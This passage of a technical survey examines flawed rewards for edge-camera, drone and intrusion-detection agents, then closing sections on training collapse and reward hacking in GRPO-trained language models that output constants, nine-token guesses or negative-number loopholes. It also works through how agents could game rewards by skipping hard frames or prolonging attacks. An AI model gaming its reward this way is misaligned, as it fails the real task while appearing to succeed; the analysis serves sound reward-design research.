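Squaring shrinks small differences in confidence. The lightest setting has an average confidence of 0.562 and the heaviest 0.648, so their squared distances from 0.6 are only 0.0014 and 0.0023. At night, with the battery half full, moving from the lightest setting to the heaviest raises the confidence term by less than 0.006, while the extra power, about one watt, lowers the reward by about 0.04.

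The results match this calculation. In four of six simulated 24-hour scenarios, using the lightest setting all day earned a higher average reward than the trained agent or any other policy compared. It met the confidence target in at most 0.03% of steps, while the trained agent met it in 46% to 62%. The lightest setting also left the battery empty for the least time, so an owner who mainly wants the camera to stay on might accept ranking it first, but one who cares about meeting the confidence target would not.

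### Overconfident detectors

Confidence would be a better substitute if it matched the chance of being right. In a calibrated detector, for example, boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes neural networks as often overconfident, and warns that they can become overconfident on new kinds of data even as their performance falls. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found overconfidence in a 3D object detector and reduced it by adjusting the scores after training.

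Overconfidence matters most when it differs between the agent's options. Suppose a light detector reports a confidence of 0.80 but is right 60% of the time, while a heavy one reports 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. A reward based on confidence is higher for the light detector, even without the energy penalty.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that calibration often breaks when the data change, so an adjustment that works in one place may fail in another. The detector may then give high scores to wrong boxes or low scores to correct ones, and the error can vary with the type and size of the object. Correcting it is difficult without labels from the new setting, and a camera in its first winter may have no labeled winter images.

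Even perfect calibration covers only the boxes that a detector draws. A detector that scores its boxes at 0.9 and is right about 90% of them is well calibrated, even if it finds only three of ten pedestrians. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is nothing to calibrate where they report no object. When the study used two detectors' confidence scores as a stand-in for that probability, recalibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size. For other sizes, the gap returned to about its original level.

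Detectors often miss objects when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of street images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. In Kuzucu and colleagues' study of foggy streets, recalibration made the confidence scores more reliable, but fog still made the boxes less precise. A confidence reward would reflect missed objects only if the remaining boxes also had lower scores.

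### Consistency and agreement with a larger model

Another substitute compares a system's answers with each other. Hribar, Shinkuma and colleagues (2021), in *Analyse or Transmit*, trained an agent for two solar-powered cameras that count vehicles at a junction. Each camera can send its picture to a server, run a small detector itself or do nothing. Once a second, on what the paper calls a guard frame, both cameras send their pictures to a larger detector on the server. The agent's reward is

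10 × (φ − 0.5), where φ = vehicles counted just before the guard frame / vehicles counted on it.

There is also a large penalty if either battery falls below 15%.

A perfect match earns 5 points. But φ compares only the counts, so one missed vehicle and one false detection cancel out. φ can also exceed 1. If the system counts six vehicles before a guard frame that shows four, φ is 1.5 and the reward is 10 rather than 5. Unless the implementation caps φ, the agent earns more from settings that overcount vehicles.

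The larger detector supplies the second count, so the reward also measures agreement with a larger model. Hribar and colleagues compared that detector's output with vehicles they had counted by hand and found an average recall of 0.99 when both cameras contributed. The trained system's recall was up to 15% higher than that of simpler rules, with no outages when it also had a forecast of incoming solar energy. In this setting, training with this substitute for the true count improved detection of real vehicles.

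When the reference model also misses objects, its agreement with a smaller model can rise even as both detect less. Suppose 100 vehicles pass in clear weather. The large model, used as the reference, finds 90, and the small model finds 72 of those, so it matches 80% of the reference detections. In fog, the large model finds only 50 of 100 vehicles, and the small model finds 45 of those. Agreement rises to 90%, while the small model's recall falls from at least 72% to about 45%.

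Designers can avoid this by using labels during training. *Efficient Object Detection in Large Images using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to decide where to zoom in, with a reward based on how much a fine detector's recall exceeds a coarse one's on labelled images. *Optimizing Edge Offloading Decisions for Object Detection* (2024) similarly trained a model, but without reinforcement learning, to predict from a weak detector's output which images would benefit most from a strong detector. In live use, that prediction is limited by the information in the weak detector's output, which may contain no sign of an object that the detector missed completely.

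### How the agent affects its own score

If the reward uses average confidence over the frames examined, an agent that chooses which frames to examine can raise its reward by skipping the hard ones. Suppose a detector has an average confidence of 0.9 on 60 easy frames and 0.5 on 40 hard ones. Examining all of them gives an average of 0.74. Skipping the hard frames raises the average to 0.9 and saves 40% of the energy, so both the confidence and energy terms improve even though the system ignores the frames where it was most likely to miss something. Dividing total confidence by all 100 frames removes the confidence gain, since skipping the hard frames would then lower the average to 0.54.

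The agent can also affect when the measurement stops. Qu, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Cumulative DNN Inference with RL-Aided Adaptive IoT Device-Edge Collaboration*, combine results from several pictures of one object until their joint confidence passes a threshold. At each step, an agent decides whether to run a small model on a new picture or send stored data to a larger one. The agent incurs a penalty if the joint confidence is too low at the deadline, but no penalty for a wrong answer.

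The method treats the results as independent once the true class is known. If a result is four times as likely for a car as for a bus, and the two are equally common, one such result makes a car 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and three make it 98% likely. But if the three pictures are nearly identical frames from a bad angle, they contain little more information than one. The true chance may then still be close to 80%, and the agent can finish the task by repeating the same mistake.

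Blocking traffic also removes evidence. If a gateway drops all packets from an address, it can no longer check whether later ones would have been harmless, so a false alarm may look like a successful defence.

The guard frames of Hribar and colleagues limit this problem because they follow a fixed schedule that the agent cannot skip. But the agent's choices still affect the batteries. In one of the paper's examples, one camera sees two of three vehicles and the other sees all three. If the second camera runs out of power, the system counts two vehicles both before the guard frame and on it. It then earns the full 5 points for detection even though its true recall is 67%, and only the battery penalty reflects the failure.

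Scheduled checks are also much less informative about rare attacks than about traffic. If staff check 100 randomly chosen windows out of 10,000, and 1% of windows contain attacks, the sample will include one attack on average, which is too few to estimate recall, and has a 37% chance of including none.

### DeepEdgeIDS without labels

The six-term reward of the two gateway agents includes the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which both require labels. In *Green Deep Reinforcement Learning for IoT Edge Intrusion Detection*, Jamshidi and colleagues keep those terms for AutoDRL-IDS and replace them for DeepEdgeIDS with

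αA + μS − ρB,

where A is anomaly confidence, S is stabilisation and B is a penalty for blocking too aggressively. The penalties for response time, energy, memory and emissions stay the same.

Stabilisation is the relative fall in the packet rate after an action:

S = max(0, rate before − rate after) / rate before.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 packets are hostile. Dropping exactly those gives S = 0.9, while dropping everything gives S = 1.0. The stabilisation term therefore rewards dropping the 100 legitimate packets too, and only the blocking penalty discourages it. If 500 packets are hostile instead, the advantage of dropping everything grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so a penalty weight high enough for severe attacks may be too low for mild ones.

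Jamshidi and colleagues give no formula for B. If B were the share of packets blocked, both terms would depend only on how many packets the agent drops. The best action would be to drop everything if μ were greater than ρ, and nothing if μ were less than ρ. No weight would make the agent single out the hostile packets. The penalty has to count blocked legitimate packets more heavily, which requires labels or an estimate of which packets are legitimate. The autoencoder could supply such an estimate, but its errors would carry over into the penalty. The published algorithm's summary of the reward omits the blocking penalty, although the equations include it.

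The stabilisation term also ignores increases in traffic. A gateway that cuts an attack from 1,000 packets per second to 100 and holds it there earns 0.9 once. A gateway that lets the traffic return and cuts it again every other step earns 0.9 each time, or 4.5 over ten steps. A gateway could do this with temporary rate limits but not with permanent blacklisting.

Anomaly confidence has a different problem. The system computes it from the autoencoder's error before the agent acts:

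A = σ((error − threshold) / threshold),

where σ keeps the result within fixed limits. The current action cannot change the current value of A. It can change whether there is another anomaly at the next step, however, and the published algorithm computes a reward only while the error is above the threshold. Once an attack ends, the agent earns nothing until the next one.

A constructed example shows the possible effect. Let all weights be 1, anomaly confidence 0.9 and total costs 0.3 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no blocking penalty. An action that ends the attack at once, with a stabilisation score of 0.9, earns

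0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5.

An agent that lets the attack run for ten steps without reducing traffic earns 0.6 per step, so its return is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.9.

Under these assumptions, letting the attack continue earns more than twice as much as stopping it. Stopping it at once would beat letting it run indefinitely only if the penalties exceeded 0.8 per step. Removing the confidence term would reverse the ranking, since stopping the attack would then return 0.6 and letting it run would return about −2.0.

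These numbers are invented, and Jamshidi and colleagues report no such behaviour. With the real weights and costs, a quick end may be better. In their test log, the gateway returned to normal operation after blacklisting the attacking addresses. In their labelled evaluation, 7.6 of every 100 alerts were false, but this does not measure how many legitimate packets the agent dropped.

The reward also has no penalty for attacks that the autoencoder misses, because these never reach the agent. Learning from this reward therefore cannot make the system better at recognising them.

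### Evidence of exploitation

A short search found no measured case of a detection agent learning to exploit a label-free or imbalanced reward. The formulas above have flaws, but whether trained agents exploit them is an open question.

Poor results on rare attacks do not by themselves show that the reward is at fault. *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) reports very low performance on R2L attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and attributes this to the small number of examples. The system performed better with a discount factor of 0.001 than with 0.9. At 0.001, future rewards hardly count, so the agent works much like an ordinary classifier, and ordinary classifiers also struggle with rare classes. To test whether the reward was responsible, researchers would have to keep the data and network the same, raise the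 reward for detecting the rare class, and see whether recall improved without a large increase in false alarms.

The closest measurement still comes from the street-camera test by Ghasemi and colleagues. There, a search guided by confidence scores usually missed its accuracy target, but the search did not train a policy.

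## Measuring latency, energy and emissions in the reward

Latency, energy and emissions can be scored without the labels that detection requires, but the designer must decide when the clock starts, which machines the power meter covers and which power stations' emissions to attribute to the device. An agent can raise its reward by shifting delay, energy use or emissions to where they aren't counted, even if the total increases.

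### Mean delay and rare long delays

Suppose a camera system takes 20 milliseconds to process each of 99 frames and 2,000 milliseconds to process one more. Its mean latency is 39.8 milliseconds, lower than that of a system that takes 45 milliseconds for every frame. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 60 centimetres in 45 milliseconds and 28 metres in 2,000 milliseconds.

Which system earns more depends on how the reward turns delay into a penalty:

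| Penalty based on | 20 ms, with one frame at 2,000 ms | Always 45 ms | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 39.8 ms | 45 ms | Uneven |
| Share of frames over 33 ms | 1% | 100% | Uneven |
| Mean lateness, as a multiple of 33 ms | 0.60 | 0.36 | Steady |
| Share of frames over 100 ms | 1% | 0% | Steady |

A mean penalty weights every millisecond equally, so an agent will accept the two-second stall if doing so saves more than 20 milliseconds on each of the other 99 frames. A deadline penalty gives no reward for finishing early, so an agent that needs only 20 of its 33 milliseconds has a reason to use the other 13 for a heavier model.

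Engineers often report the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of frames do not exceed. In this example it is 20 milliseconds, so it doesn't reveal the stall either. A percentile is also hard to build into a reward because it is not a sum over steps. The share of frames above a threshold can be written as such a sum by counting each frame above the threshold as 1 and every other frame as 0, so a designer can penalise or limit it directly.

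Infer-EDGE splits image classifiers between drones and a server. Mounesan and colleagues require each classifier to finish within a latency limit, but their reward has no term for that limit. Its latency score falls linearly as latency rises, so two tasks that take 20% and 100% of the time needed on the drone alone get the same total score as two that take 60% each, even if the limit is 70% and the slowest task exceeds it.

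### Scoring the harm that delay causes

Delay often matters only because it makes information out of date. In *To Compute or not to Compute?*, Ballotta, Peserico and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier work for minimising delay as a stand-in for performance without calculating how delay affects performance. Their agent controls sensors that track a moving system. Each sensor can send a raw measurement at once, refine it first, or sleep. The agent aims to minimise the error in the estimate of where the system is now, and this error already includes the effect of delay.

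A simplified version with one sensor shows how this works. Suppose a raw position measurement has an error variance of 1 square metre and arrives after 0.1 seconds, while a refined one has a variance of 0.1 and arrives after 0.6 seconds. If unpredictable movement adds q square metres of variance per second, the errors on arrival are

raw: 1 + 0.1q,

refined: 0.1 + 0.6q.

Refining is better when q is below 1.8, and sending raw data is better when it is above. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for each second of delay, because the object's movement determines it.

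The same reasoning explains the sleep option. The base station takes longer to combine more measurements, so an extra sensor can make the final estimate worse. The approach requires a model of how the object moves, and errors in that model become errors in the reward. It also leaves out any harm unrelated to stale information, such as a user's annoyance at waiting.

### When the clock starts and whose delay counts

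Processing frames in batches can save a lot of energy. Nguyen and Pan (2026), in *CARB*, measured image networks on a graphics processor (GPU) and found that energy per billion operations fell from 14.81 joules with batches of one to four pictures to 2.52 joules with batches of 17 to 64. But at 30 frames per second, the first picture in a batch of 17 waits 0.53 seconds for the last. If latency is measured from when the batch enters the network, this wait is not counted, and an agent that can set the batch size will save energy with no apparent increase in latency.

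An agent's choices can also delay jobs from other missions that share the server. Infer-EDGE counts the time that a drone's task waits in the server's queue, but its reward includes no penalty for making those other jobs wait.

Latency excludes work done outside the path from input to decision. Jamshidi and colleagues found that DeepEdgeIDS decides faster than AutoDRL-IDS but uses more energy. The DeepEdgeIDS autoencoder scores the current traffic immediately, whereas AutoDRL-IDS must first process a sequence of traffic. DeepEdgeIDS then continues to extract features, replay stored experience and update its policy in the background. Jamshidi and colleagues warn that its advantage is a shorter delay per decision, not less total computation. A latency penalty therefore cannot replace an energy penalty here.

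### Energy on the device and on the server

Infer-EDGE's energy term covers computing and transmission on the drone. Mounesan and colleagues leave out the server's energy because they assume the server has a power source for the whole mission. Their reported energy savings of up to 92% therefore apply only to the drone.

Infer-EDGE did not measure the server's energy use, so this example uses invented figures to show how its energy score can miss an increase in total energy. Suppose a classifier uses 10 joules when it runs entirely on the drone. After a split, the drone uses 1 joule to run the early layers and send the result, and the server draws an extra 100 watts for a quarter of a second to finish the job. The server uses 25 joules, so total energy rises from 10 joules to 26. Infer-EDGE's energy score would still be 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, because it counts only the drone's energy, which falls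 from 10 joules to 1.

This boundary is right if the goal is to keep the drones flying, because battery life limits the mission and a joule on the drone therefore matters far more than one on a mains-powered server. It is wrong for reducing the electricity bill or emissions. It is also doubtful if the server runs on a generator with limited fuel, which is plausible for the temporary deployments that Infer-EDGE is meant for.

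A designer who cares about both can meter each machine and weight its energy separately. In the example, offloading saves 9 joules on the drone and uses 25 on the server, so it is worthwhile if a drone joule is worth more than 25/9, or about 2.8, server joules. This counts only the extra energy the server uses, which is correct if the server would be running anyway. If it is switched on only for the drones, its idle power counts too, and at 60 watts that adds 216,000 joules per hour.

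### Estimating energy without a meter

Many systems estimate energy from something easier to observe, such as the number of arithmetic operations, the running time or how busy the processor is. Nguyen and Pan tested such substitutes on 13,419 network configurations. Energy correlated strongly with the number of operations (0.91), but much less with GPU utilisation (0.37). The GPU figure may be somewhat too low, because they sampled utilisation during a separate training pass.

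A correlation of 0.91 across thousands of very different networks still allows large errors when comparing two particular options. The batch sizes above differ almost sixfold in energy per operation, which a count of operations does not capture. Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), which studied language models that analyse computer code, found no correlation between operations and energy on one task and a positive correlation on another. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes earlier research on image classifiers in which operation counts helped to rank types of network but could not replace energy measurements.

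Operation counts can make light models, especially, look more efficient than they are. MobileNet is designed to need few operations, but many of its layers are smaller than the blocks in which the GPU computes, so part of each block is wasted. *Pagoda* (2025) puts this overhead at 38% on a small Nvidia edge computer. An agent whose energy penalty uses the operation count would therefore overestimate the energy saved by switching to MobileNet.

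Running time is a better guide to energy use, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, but it works only while power stays roughly constant. Between the least and most demanding groups of workloads in Nguyen and Pan's data, latency rose 11.2-fold and energy 35.4-fold, so average power must have roughly tripled. A designer also cannot carry the energy penalty over to new hardware unchanged. On an older GPU, the same networks used more energy but ranked in roughly the same order, and no single multiplier converted one GPU's readings into the other's.

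Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 50 models on a workstation and compared two common methods of estimating energy use with readings from a meter at the wall socket. Both methods had errors of up to 40%. One assumes that the processor always draws the same power, which was too high for small models and too low for large ones. The other, a program called CodeCarbon, reads the processors' sensors and always underestimated energy use because it misses parts such as the power supply.

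These two errors affect an agent differently. If software reports 80% of the true energy for every option, raising the energy weight by a quarter corrects the error. But no weight can correct an error that differs between options. Suppose a light and a heavy detector take equally long but draw 200 and 500 watts. A method that assumes 300 watts for both gives them the same energy estimate, so the energy term in the reward doesn't favor the light one.

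Energy estimates differ partly because tools measure different parts of the system. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared four tools with a wattmeter and found that they reported 13% to 96% of its reading. Some of the tools are designed to isolate the energy used by one program, while a wattmeter covers the whole machine. Counting one program is reasonable if the machine would be on anyway, but it leaves out any work the agent causes in other programs.

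All of these measurements come from hardware much larger than a gateway. Fischer found bigger errors when models ran on the main processor instead of the GPU, which suggests that small devices without a GPU may have the same problem. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate energy as power multiplied by time but do not explain how they obtained the power readings. A basic wall meter costs less than €10, so a team could measure a device once at each setting and use those values in the reward.

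### Energy and carbon as one penalty

The gateway reward penalizes energy with weight δ and carbon emissions with weight ζ. Since emissions are energy times carbon intensity κ, the two penalties act as one energy penalty with weight δ + ζκ. If κ is constant, a designer could remove the carbon term, raise δ by ζκ and get the same policy. An experiment that removes the carbon term without this adjustment tests only the effect of a lower energy weight.

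A reward can penalize both energy and emissions without counting the same harm twice. Suppose δ stands for an electricity price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and ζ for climate damage of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If each kilowatt-hour emits 400 grams, the damage is 4 cents and the full penalty is 34 cents. This total is correct because the electricity bill and the climate damage are separate costs. But if the designer had already set δ at 34 cents to include climate damage, the carbon term would raise the penalty to 38 cents and count that damage twice.

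Jamshidi and colleagues also define a Pareto front between energy and emissions. With a constant κ, the policy that uses the least energy also emits the least, so the front is a single point. A trade-off appears only when κ varies. For example, using 12 joules at 200 grams per kilowatt-hour produces lower emissions than using 10 joules at 400.

Even then, variation in κ helps only if the agent can observe it and respond. DeepEdgeIDS observes traffic and anomaly scores but neither carbon intensity nor the time of day, so it would see changes in κ only as unexplained changes in reward. It also cannot control when attacks happen. A detector can usually respond to a high κ only by doing less, which makes it weaker at predictable hours. Retraining and analysing old logs are better suited to this kind of scheduling because they can wait until the grid is cleaner.

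In the example above, raising κ from 200 to 600 grams increases the full penalty only from 32 to 36 cents. Unless the carbon weight is much larger than in this example, the hourly signal will rarely change which setting is best.

### Average and marginal carbon intensity

κ can be either the average or the marginal carbon intensity of a grid. Average carbon intensity is the grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions when demand changes slightly. The two differ because only some power stations respond to a change in demand.

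*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three generators, which the grid uses in order of price to meet a demand of 48 megawatts. The cheapest supplies 25 megawatts, the next 20 and the most expensive the last 3. If they emit 1, 0.6 and 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the average is 0.78, but saving one megawatt-hour avoids only 0.2 tonnes because the most expensive generator cuts its output first. If the cheapest and most expensive generators swap emission rates, the average falls to 0.42, but saving one megawatt-hour avoids 1 tonne. An agent guided by the average would try harder to save electricity on the first grid, even though the same saving avoids five times the emissions on the second.

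Real grids show the same conflict. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared hourly data for 65 regions and found that the two signals were negatively correlated in 36 of them. It then simulated one-hour computing jobs that could wait up to a day. Scheduling by the average signal cut emissions by 18% as measured by that signal, but raised them as measured by the marginal signal. Scheduling by the marginal signal cut emissions by 11% as measured by the marginal signal, but raised them as measured by the average signal.

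The choice of signal can also change which region looks cleaner for computing. Ontario has low average emissions because most of its power is nuclear and hydroelectric, but extra demand there may start up gas plants. Extra demand in California may use solar or wind power that would otherwise go to waste. Sukprasert and colleagues give this explanation, although another passage of their paper reverses the two regions. The data for the two signals came from different companies, so differences in the companies' methods may explain part of the discrepancy.

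The marginal rate is the right concept for an agent meant to reduce emissions, because it describes how a decision changes them. *CATS* (2026), which simulates carbon-aware scheduling in data centres, uses it for that reason. However, nobody can observe the marginal rate. In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) object that estimates come from opaque models that outsiders cannot verify, and note that Electricity Maps, a leading data provider, has stopped offering them. They would rather have grids publish how much surplus power is available. The average rate is easier to verify, so companies use it to report their emissions.

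A simulation of the Texas grid partly supports both sides. Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers*, shifted the consumption of a 400-megawatt data centre between hours of the day and recalculated which power stations would run. Following average intensity cut yearly emissions by 10,900 tonnes at one site but raised them by 8,800 at another. Following a commercial estimate of the marginal rate cut them by 10,200 and 1,600 tonnes, so it did better only at the second site. Following the local electricity price cut them most, by 20,800 and 6,300 tonnes, partly because very low prices tend to mean that wind power is being wasted.

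Unlike data centres, detectors use too little power to change which power stations respond. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, modelled PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. For a sudden increase of 1 gigawatt, the marginal rate was wrong by more than 10% in most hours of every month of 2025 except July. For 50 megawatts, the error was that large in about one hour in ten. They cite a German model in which the rate stayed exact for changes of about 5 megawatts, the combined draw of a million 5-watt gateways.

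The marginal rate is erratic, which is still a problem for small devices. At one location on the PJM grid, the type of plant that set the published rate changed from one five-minute interval to the next more than half the time. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared the same weekday in two successive weeks and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern, while marginal intensity did not. An agent can therefore learn the daily pattern of average intensity fairly easily, but may choose the wrong hours by following it.

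The choice between average and marginal emissions intensity also changes the effective weight on emissions. In January 2025, average intensity on the PJM grid was 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but Shi and Yan calculate that each extra megawatt-hour of demand caused 0.65 tonnes. Using the second figure instead of the first has the same effect as multiplying ζ by almost 1.9.

A detector that must run all day in one place probably loses very little by using a fixed yearly estimate of the marginal rate in its energy weight. The hourly signal matters more for an agent that can choose between servers in different regions or decide when to retrain. Over several years, even a perfect marginal rate can be misleading, because it assumes that the existing power stations stay the same. Chen and colleagues point to research in which the marginal rate did worse than the average rate over such periods,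 since lasting changes in demand also affect which plants companies build.

### Energy used for learning

Training happens before deployment, so the energy it uses is the same whatever the finished agent does. Including that energy in the reward for each step would change nothing, but it belongs in any comparison between the agent and a simple rule that needs no training.

The energy used can be large relative to a small device's consumption. Fischer's tests took less than three days on one workstation and used 20 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 5-watt gateway uses in 167 days. If training an agent used the same amount and the agent then reduced the gateway's power by 10%, it would save 0.012 kilowatt-hours a day and take more than four and a half years to recover the training energy. If 1,000 gateways used the same policy, recovery would take less than two days. Every extra training run to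 tune the weights lengthens these times.

This boundary can distort comparisons such as the one between the two gateway agents. DeepEdgeIDS learns on the gateway, so energy readings taken there include its learning. AutoDRL-IDS does much of its learning offline, and Jamshidi and colleagues give no energy figure for that stage. Their measurements therefore show which agent uses less energy in operation, but not overall.

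The reward could reasonably include continual learning if the agent could pause it. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest controlling the updates adaptively as future work. The timing of the rewards would then need care, because pausing saves energy immediately but causes harm later, when a new kind of attack arrives. The current reward would not count all of that harm, since it ignores attacks the autoencoder misses.

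## Why training can settle on the term that is easiest to earn

Training can end in collapse, where the policy earns one easy term and fails at the main task, even when every term in the reward measures the right thing. An agent can usually save energy or time from the start of training, but it often needs more training before it can detect accurately.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe a collapse of this kind in image recognition in *InstaNAS*. They trained a controller to select which parts of a large neural network to run on each picture, so that simple pictures take less time than difficult ones. Sometimes the controller ended up selecting the same extremely fast network for every picture, and accuracy was close to random guessing.

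One possible reason, suggested by Cheng and colleagues, is that few of the available networks are both fast and accurate, so the controller rarely finds one by chance. It can easily find a network that is merely fast by picking the simplest parts. During early exploration, the controller therefore gets rewards for speed long before it gets them for accuracy.

Their remedy, which they call a dynamic reward, withholds the reward for extreme speed at first. The latency score is

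R_A = −(z − U)(z − L) / γ, with γ = ((U − L)/2)²,

where z is the latency of the chosen network and U and L are upper and lower bounds. The score is 1 midway between the bounds and 0 at either of them. With bounds of 40 and 100 milliseconds, a network that takes 70 milliseconds scores 1, one that takes 50 scores 0.56, and one that takes 40 scores nothing. The upper bound falls during training, so the best-paid latency falls gradually too. The latency score also multiplies the accuracy reward only when that reward is positive, so speed earns nothing on a picture that the network gets wrong. On a standard set of small pictures, the resulting system was slightly more accurate than MobileNetV2, the network it was modelled on, and 48.9% faster.

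The controller and the large network trained in turns, which created another route to collapse. The parts that the controller picked most often got the most training and became more accurate, which made the controller more likely to pick them again. Cheng and colleagues weakened this loop by shuffling the controller's choices among the pictures in a batch whenever they trained the network. Without the shuffling, the search usually failed at the beginning.

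### How an early lead grows

In a hypothetical gateway, an agent can respond to each attack at once, without inspecting the traffic, and always earn 1 point for speed. Or it can inspect the traffic, block one of ten suspicious addresses, and earn 2 points if it picks the right one. An untrained agent guesses right one time in ten, so inspecting earns 0.2 points on average. Training therefore makes the quick response more likely.

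Once the agent skips inspection 99% of the time, 1,000 attacks give it only ten inspections and about one success, which is very little to learn from. With enough practice, it might block the right address 90% of the time and earn 1.8 points per attack, but it no longer gets that practice. It has settled on a policy that earns little more than half the available reward.

If blocking the right address earned only 1 point, even the skilled agent would average just 0.9, and skipping inspection would be the best policy under the reward. The agent would behave as it did in the original example, but the fault would lie in the reward rather than the training, so more exploration could no longer help.

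Controlled evidence on these failures comes mostly from language models. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model learned a hard problem much more slowly when it also trained on an unrelated easy problem, on which it began to earn reward early.

### A model with two rewards

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage:

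advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analysed what happens when GRPO combines a main reward, such as correctness, with a side reward, such as brevity. In their mathematical model, each reward is either earned or not, and the policy has three actions with these chances of each outcome:

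| Action | Both rewards | Main only | Side only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Hard | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The easy action always earns the side reward. The number η is the chance that one answer earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that the hard action earns the main reward when it does not earn both.

The theorem covers any combined reward that pays the same for either success alone, pays more for one success than for none, and pays at least as much for both as for one. A plain sum with equal weights qualifies. The easy action's average reward then exceeds the hard action's by

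(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (pay for one success − pay for none),

which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. With a plain sum, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action earns 1.10 on average and the hard one 1.01.

Li and colleagues prove that the probability of the easy action then approaches 1 from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof uses the fact that an answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other rewards in the group stay the same. The easy action therefore has the highest average advantage of the three. Advantages average to zero across the policy, so the easy action's is positive and the idle action's is negative, and the probability of idling falls toward zero. With only two actions left, the easy one earns more than the average and the hard one less, so the probability of the easy one keeps rising.

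Training can settle on the easy action even if the hard one is much more likely at the start. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the hard action, 5% of the easy one and 50% of idling. The hard action became more likely at first because it earned much more reward than idling. As idling disappeared, the easy action replaced the hard one, and its probability reached 99% after 10,235 updates. If the designer valued the main reward at 0.9 and the side reward at 0.1, always choosing the hard action would be worth 0.83 and always choosing the easy one would be worth 0.19.

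In the theorem, training settles on the easy action because it earns more, whether or not it has an early lead. When ρ = 1, the two actions earn equally well, and training settles on whichever is more likely at the start.

The result assumes that the chance ρ stays fixed, so the hard action never improves with practice. It also assumes that training follows the average update, whereas a real run samples a limited number of answers and may never try a rare one. The takeover can also be slow, taking a million updates in one calculation with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8.

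### Runs that lost correctness

Li and colleagues then trained real language models, mainly the small Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In one experiment, the models wrote programs and earned a main reward for passing every test and a side reward for running in under 60 milliseconds. The researchers measured success by pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

Qwen3-1.7B reached a pass@4 of 0.325 when trained on correctness alone, but only 0.096 when speed counted as much as correctness, which is below the untrained model's 0.176. Mean running time fell from 359 to 12 milliseconds. In one printed example, the program outputs a constant without reading its input.

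Three other tests used different side rewards. The first rewarded keeping the answer to a mathematics problem under 200 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct. The second rewarded giving a negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the third rewarded writing a program that exits within 3 milliseconds. These last two were deliberate loopholes that almost never went with a correct answer. The table gives pass@4 for each test.

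| Side reward and model | Untrained | Correctness alone | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer, 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Brief answer, 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Negative answer, 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Negative answer, 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 |
| Fast program, 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | Not reported |
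| Fast program, 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | Not reported |
| Immediate exit, 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | Not reported |
| Immediate exit, 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | Not reported |

In the brevity test, the average answer shrank from more than 300 tokens to nine, which is enough for a guess but not for any intermediate steps. Short correct solutions existed, but the models did not learn to find them reliably.

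With equal weights, the collapsed model earned a higher reward than a model trained on correctness alone. On single attempts, the collapsed 4B model was brief 100% of the time and correct 20.7% of the time, so it earned 1.207 points per answer. The model trained on correctness alone was brief 19.9% of the time and correct 50.3% of the time, and would have earned 0.702. Some of the collapsed model's guesses were right, so it also gave more answers that were both correct and brief, and an owner who had no use for long answers might prefer it.

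Larger models and different data gave less uniform results. In some runs with a brevity reward, two Llama models kept 55% to 62% accuracy by fitting their reasoning into the token limit, compared with 77% when rewarded for correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter model collapsed to nine-token answers early in training, recovered, and then fluctuated. With the negative-answer reward, the same model was as accurate as the correctness-only model for most of the run before its accuracy fell to 4.4%, so stopping early would have made the reward look safe.

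Penalties developers use in practice can do milder damage. *Step-GRPO* (2026) reports that a fixed length penalty quickly shortened a model's answers but lowered its accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

### Why a small weight may not help

In GRPO, a small weight on the side reward may not prevent collapse, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that weight.

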